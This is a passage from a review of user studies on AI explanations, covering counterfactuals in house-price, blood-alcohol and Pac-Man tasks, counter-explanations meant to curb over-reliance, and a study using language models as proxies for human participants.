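1. For 20 houses, they saw the AI's price and the explanation, then estimated the true price.
2. For another 20, they saw only the house's features, and estimated both the true price and the AI's price. They saw the AI's price and the explanation afterwards.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether the AI or they themselves should set the price. Half of these houses had three features hidden.

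The table compares the two counterfactual groups with the group that had no explanations.

| Measure | Ranges | Single-point counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Error in estimating the true price, AI's price visible | Smaller (p < 0.05) | No significant difference (p = 0.079) |
| Error in estimating the true price, AI's price hidden | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Error in predicting the AI's price | No significant difference | No significant difference |
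| Choosing the AI, all features visible | More often (p < 0.01) | No significant difference |
| Choosing the AI, some features hidden | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Feature importance scores made no significant difference on any of these measures.

The data support the statement in the paper's discussion that the types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, rather than the abstract's claim that the results clearly show the superiority of ranges. In standardised units, ranges reduced the price error by 0.164 and single-point counterfactuals reduced it by 0.123. Only the reduction for ranges was statistically significant, but the single-point result narrowly missed the threshold, so this is weak evidence that ranges are better. The p-value for the single-point group implies a standard error of about 0.07. If the groups were of similar size,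 the gap of 0.04 between the two types is well within what chance would produce.

The smaller price error may mean only that participants moved closer to the AI's price, which they could see when they made these estimates. This is a simpler explanation than the one Röber and colleagues give, that people understood the model better. In the third stage, people in all groups tended to make larger errors when they set the price themselves than when they followed the AI, so moving closer to its price would probably have helped. Ranges did make people more willing to follow the AI. Once the AI's price was hidden, the group that had seen ranges did no better than the others at estimating either price.

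It is also unclear whether the extra reliance was appropriate. It probably helped on average, since the AI's prices tended to be closer to the truth. But the experiment does not show whether people could tell which houses the AI had priced badly. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that testing this would require varying the model's accuracy.

Developers choosing between the two formats have some reason to try ranges, but no good evidence yet that single-point counterfactuals are worse.

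### Learning a rule about blood alcohol

Warren and colleagues found a benefit from single-point counterfactuals on a simpler task. Participants judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. A simulated app gave the answer using a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full.

In each of the first 40 cases, participants made a judgement and then saw the app's answer in a sentence that depended on their group. For example, the counterfactual group might read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The causal group would read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group would read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

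| | Counterfactual | Causal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 43 | 43 |
| Correct predictions, all 80 cases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction score | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust score | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's answers significantly better than the control group did (p = 0.003). The causal group did not differ significantly from either the counterfactual group (p = 0.245) or the control group (p = 0.186), though a separate trend test supported the order of the three groups. Half of the cases were over the limit, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. The counterfactual group scored 4.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw no explanation, a difference of between three and four correct answers out of 80.

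The benefit did not differ significantly between the two halves of the experiment. This suggests that people, unlike those in the house-price study, had learned something they could use once the explanations were gone. One possible reason is that each sentence about blood alcohol changed a single feature, whereas the house-price model had ten features and its counterfactuals could change several at once.

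People's ratings did not match how well they predicted the app's output. People were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations and trusted the app more, although the two groups predicted its output about equally well. The causal group made slightly more correct predictions than the control group but gave lower ratings, though the difference in ratings was not significant. A designer relying on ratings alone would have concluded that causal explanations were worse than no explanation.

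Warren and colleagues describe a more worrying mismatch in an earlier study of an app for people with diabetes. Explanations based on contrasting rules made participants feel they understood the app better, but participants were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

The kind of feature also mattered. In the second half, participants in all groups improved at cases about gender and stomach fullness, which have two possible values each, but not at cases about units, weight or time. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of different values may matter more than whether a feature is numerical. In the loan example, an applicant might therefore learn more from a missed payment than from an income target of 53.75, though the study did not test this with loans.

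### Understanding an agent and choosing one

A person who understands what an agent is trying to do may still not know when to use it. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler et al., 2023) tested both abilities with three agents trained to play Pac-Man. One agent earned the most points for eating blue ghosts, another earned points only for eating the pills that turn ghosts blue, and the third earned points for staying alive.

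Participants saw five game situations for each agent and picked the objects they thought mattered most to its decisions. Two groups also saw generated images of a similar situation, meant to make the agent move differently. For example, an agent that avoids a route with a ghost on it might take that route in an image without the ghost.

Participants who saw no counterfactuals identified the right object for an average of 0.80 of the three agents. Those who saw counterfactuals from Huber and colleagues' method averaged 1.65, a significant improvement (p = 0.001), and those who saw images from an older method averaged 1.18.

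Participants then chose which agent should play for them, either to score points or to survive. Neither kind of counterfactual improved these choices significantly. Huber and colleagues point out that this task also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that an agent that survives longer will have the higher score. A loan officer could face the same difficulty if she knew which features a model used but not which of them predict repayment.

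The counterfactuals did not make participants more satisfied, and some complained about visual artefacts. In separate tests on the Pac-Man agents, only 46 to 59 percent of the images from the better method made the agent take the intended action. Participants therefore probably saw many invalid images, and valid ones might have helped more.

However, the reported improvement may be too large. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group and analysed all 30 in the control group, but only 23 in the group that used their method. One reason for exclusion was never looking at a counterfactual, which could not apply to the control group. The remaining 23 may have been more attentive than the average participant.

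Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) used "counterfactual" more loosely in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*. They moved an agent to unfamiliar parts of a small maze and recorded what it did there, rather than looking for a change that would alter its decision. Participants watched ten of these videos, then had to choose which of three options showed how the agent would behave from a new starting point.

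They were right 36.38 percent of the time, while guessing would give 33.3 percent. This was significantly better than the other two groups, which scored 4 and 15 percent, but mainly because those groups did far worse than guessing. Those two groups had only seen the agent start in a room where it usually succeeded, and the test began in a room where it usually failed. The more varied videos seem to have prevented a wrong conclusion without giving people a correct one. Each group had only ten people. On a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed, the groups did not differ significantly.

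### Giving reasons why the AI may be wrong

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) directly measured how often people accepted wrong advice, which none of the experiments above did. Its experiments used school science questions and medical diagnoses. The participants who made diagnoses were doctors recruited online. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

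Trust strongly affected whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnosis when their own first answer differed from it. In these cases, doctors whose trust was high accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent when trust was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason then added a counter-explanation whenever a participant's trust was above 8. GPT-4o had written these short texts in advance, each giving one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. When trust was this high, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent, depending on the task and the AI, and made final decisions more accurate.

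Showing counter-explanations every time helped less. With an AI that overstated its confidence, high-trust participants who always saw them did worse than those who saw none, perhaps because they stopped reading the explanations closely. On the science questions, a forced ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced poor reliance on the AI, so some of the benefit may come from slowing people down.

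Most of these experiments used a simulated AI whose accuracy the researchers controlled. In a smaller test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, participants with low trust also received supporting explanations. Over-reliance at moments of high trust fell from 56.4 to 42.4 percent, and under-reliance at moments of low trust fell from 65.1 to 44.4 percent. The main practical obstacle is that people had to report their trust after every problem. The researchers tried five ways of inferring trust from behaviour, but none reliably detected when it was high or low.

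Counter-explanations and counterfactuals offer different evidence. Suppose a model refuses the loan applicant with an income of 40. A counter-explanation might be that the missed payment could be a clerical error. This gives the officer a reason to doubt the refusal, but the reason may be false or unrelated to how the model works. The counterfactual is that the model would approve the applicant if the income were 53.75. Rerunning the model can confirm this, but it can't show whether the refusal was right.

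A counterfactual can still raise doubt about a prediction if it looks unreasonable. The engineers at Facebook who reviewed predictions about code used implausible counterfactuals as their main clue that a prediction was wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason did not test counterfactuals, but their results suggest that showing an implausible one could help when the reviewer's trust is high.

Raees and Papangelis found a similar pattern in their review. In the studies they classified, explanations that highlight features or show similar examples had no clear effect on appropriate reliance, but methods that made people think harder or offered a second opinion had positive effects. The review does not list counterfactuals separately or combine effect sizes across studies, so it is only indirect evidence about counterfactuals.

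The review also found that few studies involved the people who would use these systems at work. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, and seven used simulated AI systems. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. A researcher who measures only over-reliance could mistake general distrust for good judgement, because a person who rejects all of an AI's advice never accepts its mistakes.

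### Can language models stand in for human participants?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, which partly explains why so few papers include them. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (November 2026) propose using language models to compare explanations before testing them on people. They adapted five published experiments, gave them to 14 models and checked whether each model ranked the explanations in the same order as the human participants had.

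They compare rankings because a model's scores may be too high or too low throughout. Let h₁ and h₂ be people's average scores with two explanations, and e₁ and e₂ the amounts by which the model's averages differ from them. The model is certain to preserve the order if

|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|

A model that scores 20 points above people in both conditions therefore still ranks the two conditions correctly. But in the blood alcohol study, the counterfactual and causal groups were only 2.2 points apart. If the model's error differed by more than that between the two conditions, it could reverse their ranking.

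The next table gives the average rank correlation across the 14 models, where 1 means the same order as in the human study and −1 means the reverse.

| Experiment | Human result to reproduce | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating film recommendations | Order of six explanations | 0.76 |
| Learning a rule | Counterfactual, then causal, then control | 0.71 |
| Predicting people's income with AI advice | Advice with similar cases, then no advice, then advice with highlighted features | 0.67 |
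| Improving a diabetes classifier | Information on both data and model, then data only, then model only | 0.57 |
| Rating changes to get a loan | Smaller changes are more acceptable | 0.51 |

The overall average was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88. These figures are less precise than they look because three of the five experiments ranked only three conditions, and a random order of three scores 0.5 or better half the time.

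The rule-learning experiment is the most relevant to counterfactuals. Kenny and colleagues took the human result from *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems* (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2024), the extended version of the blood alcohol study. Eight of the 14 models reproduced the order of the human result exactly. A random order would match one time in six, so we would expect two or three matches from 14 independent guesses.

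However, the models did a different task from the people. The models probably already knew the blood alcohol formula, so Kenny and colleagues replaced it with an invented rule about unnamed features. Models in the control condition saw five labelled examples, while those in the counterfactual condition saw the same five and an altered version of each with the opposite label. The five extra examples might be enough to explain their better scores. People who read a counterfactual also get an extra example, but they have to notice and remember it over 40 cases.

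The diabetes experiment was one of two in which the rankings were least reliable. Each model had five attempts to improve a classifier by changing its training data. Two Claude models ranked the conditions closer to the reverse of the human order than to the human order itself, and only five of the 14 models had a 95 percent interval entirely above zero. The differences between the human groups were small, and some models misread the information they received or repeated changes that had already failed.

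The other was a second test of reliance, in which participants identified people's professions from short biographies. The models were already so accurate on their own that advice could hardly help them. Kenny and colleagues therefore made the income task their main reliance result and reported the biographies in an appendix. This is reasonable, but it makes the headline average look better than it would if all the experiments were included. The problem may also grow as models improve, because models that do well without advice are poor substitutes for people who need it.

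Another problem with the loan experiment is that researchers disagree about what the human study found. Kenny and colleagues say it showed a moderate link between the size of a change and people's willingness to make it, while Choudhury and colleagues say it found no such correlation. Until that is settled, it is hard to say what a model should reproduce.

Kenny and colleagues say their method should complement user testing, not replace it, and their results support that. Models agreed with people more often when the difference between two human groups was large. A researcher testing a new explanation does not know how large the difference will be, so she cannot tell from the models alone whether to trust their ranking.

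Collecting more responses from a model does not solve this. With 100 responses per condition, a model's ranking usually matched the ranking from its full set of responses, but this only shows that the model's ranking is stable. Repeated responses from one model also don't represent people who differ in expertise, attention or willingness to question a machine.

Most importantly for oversight, none of the five experiments measured how often the language model accepted wrong advice. They measured accuracy, improvement of a classifier, and ratings of films and loan advice. A language model that ranks explanations by accuracy in the same order as people could still accept different mistakes, as the example of the loan officer whose accuracy stayed at 70 percent shows. Developers can use language models as stand-ins for people to discard weak designs or find confusing instructions cheaply. To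 find out whether an explanation makes doctors overlook a model's errors, developers still have to give doctors some wrong advice and count how often the doctors accept it.
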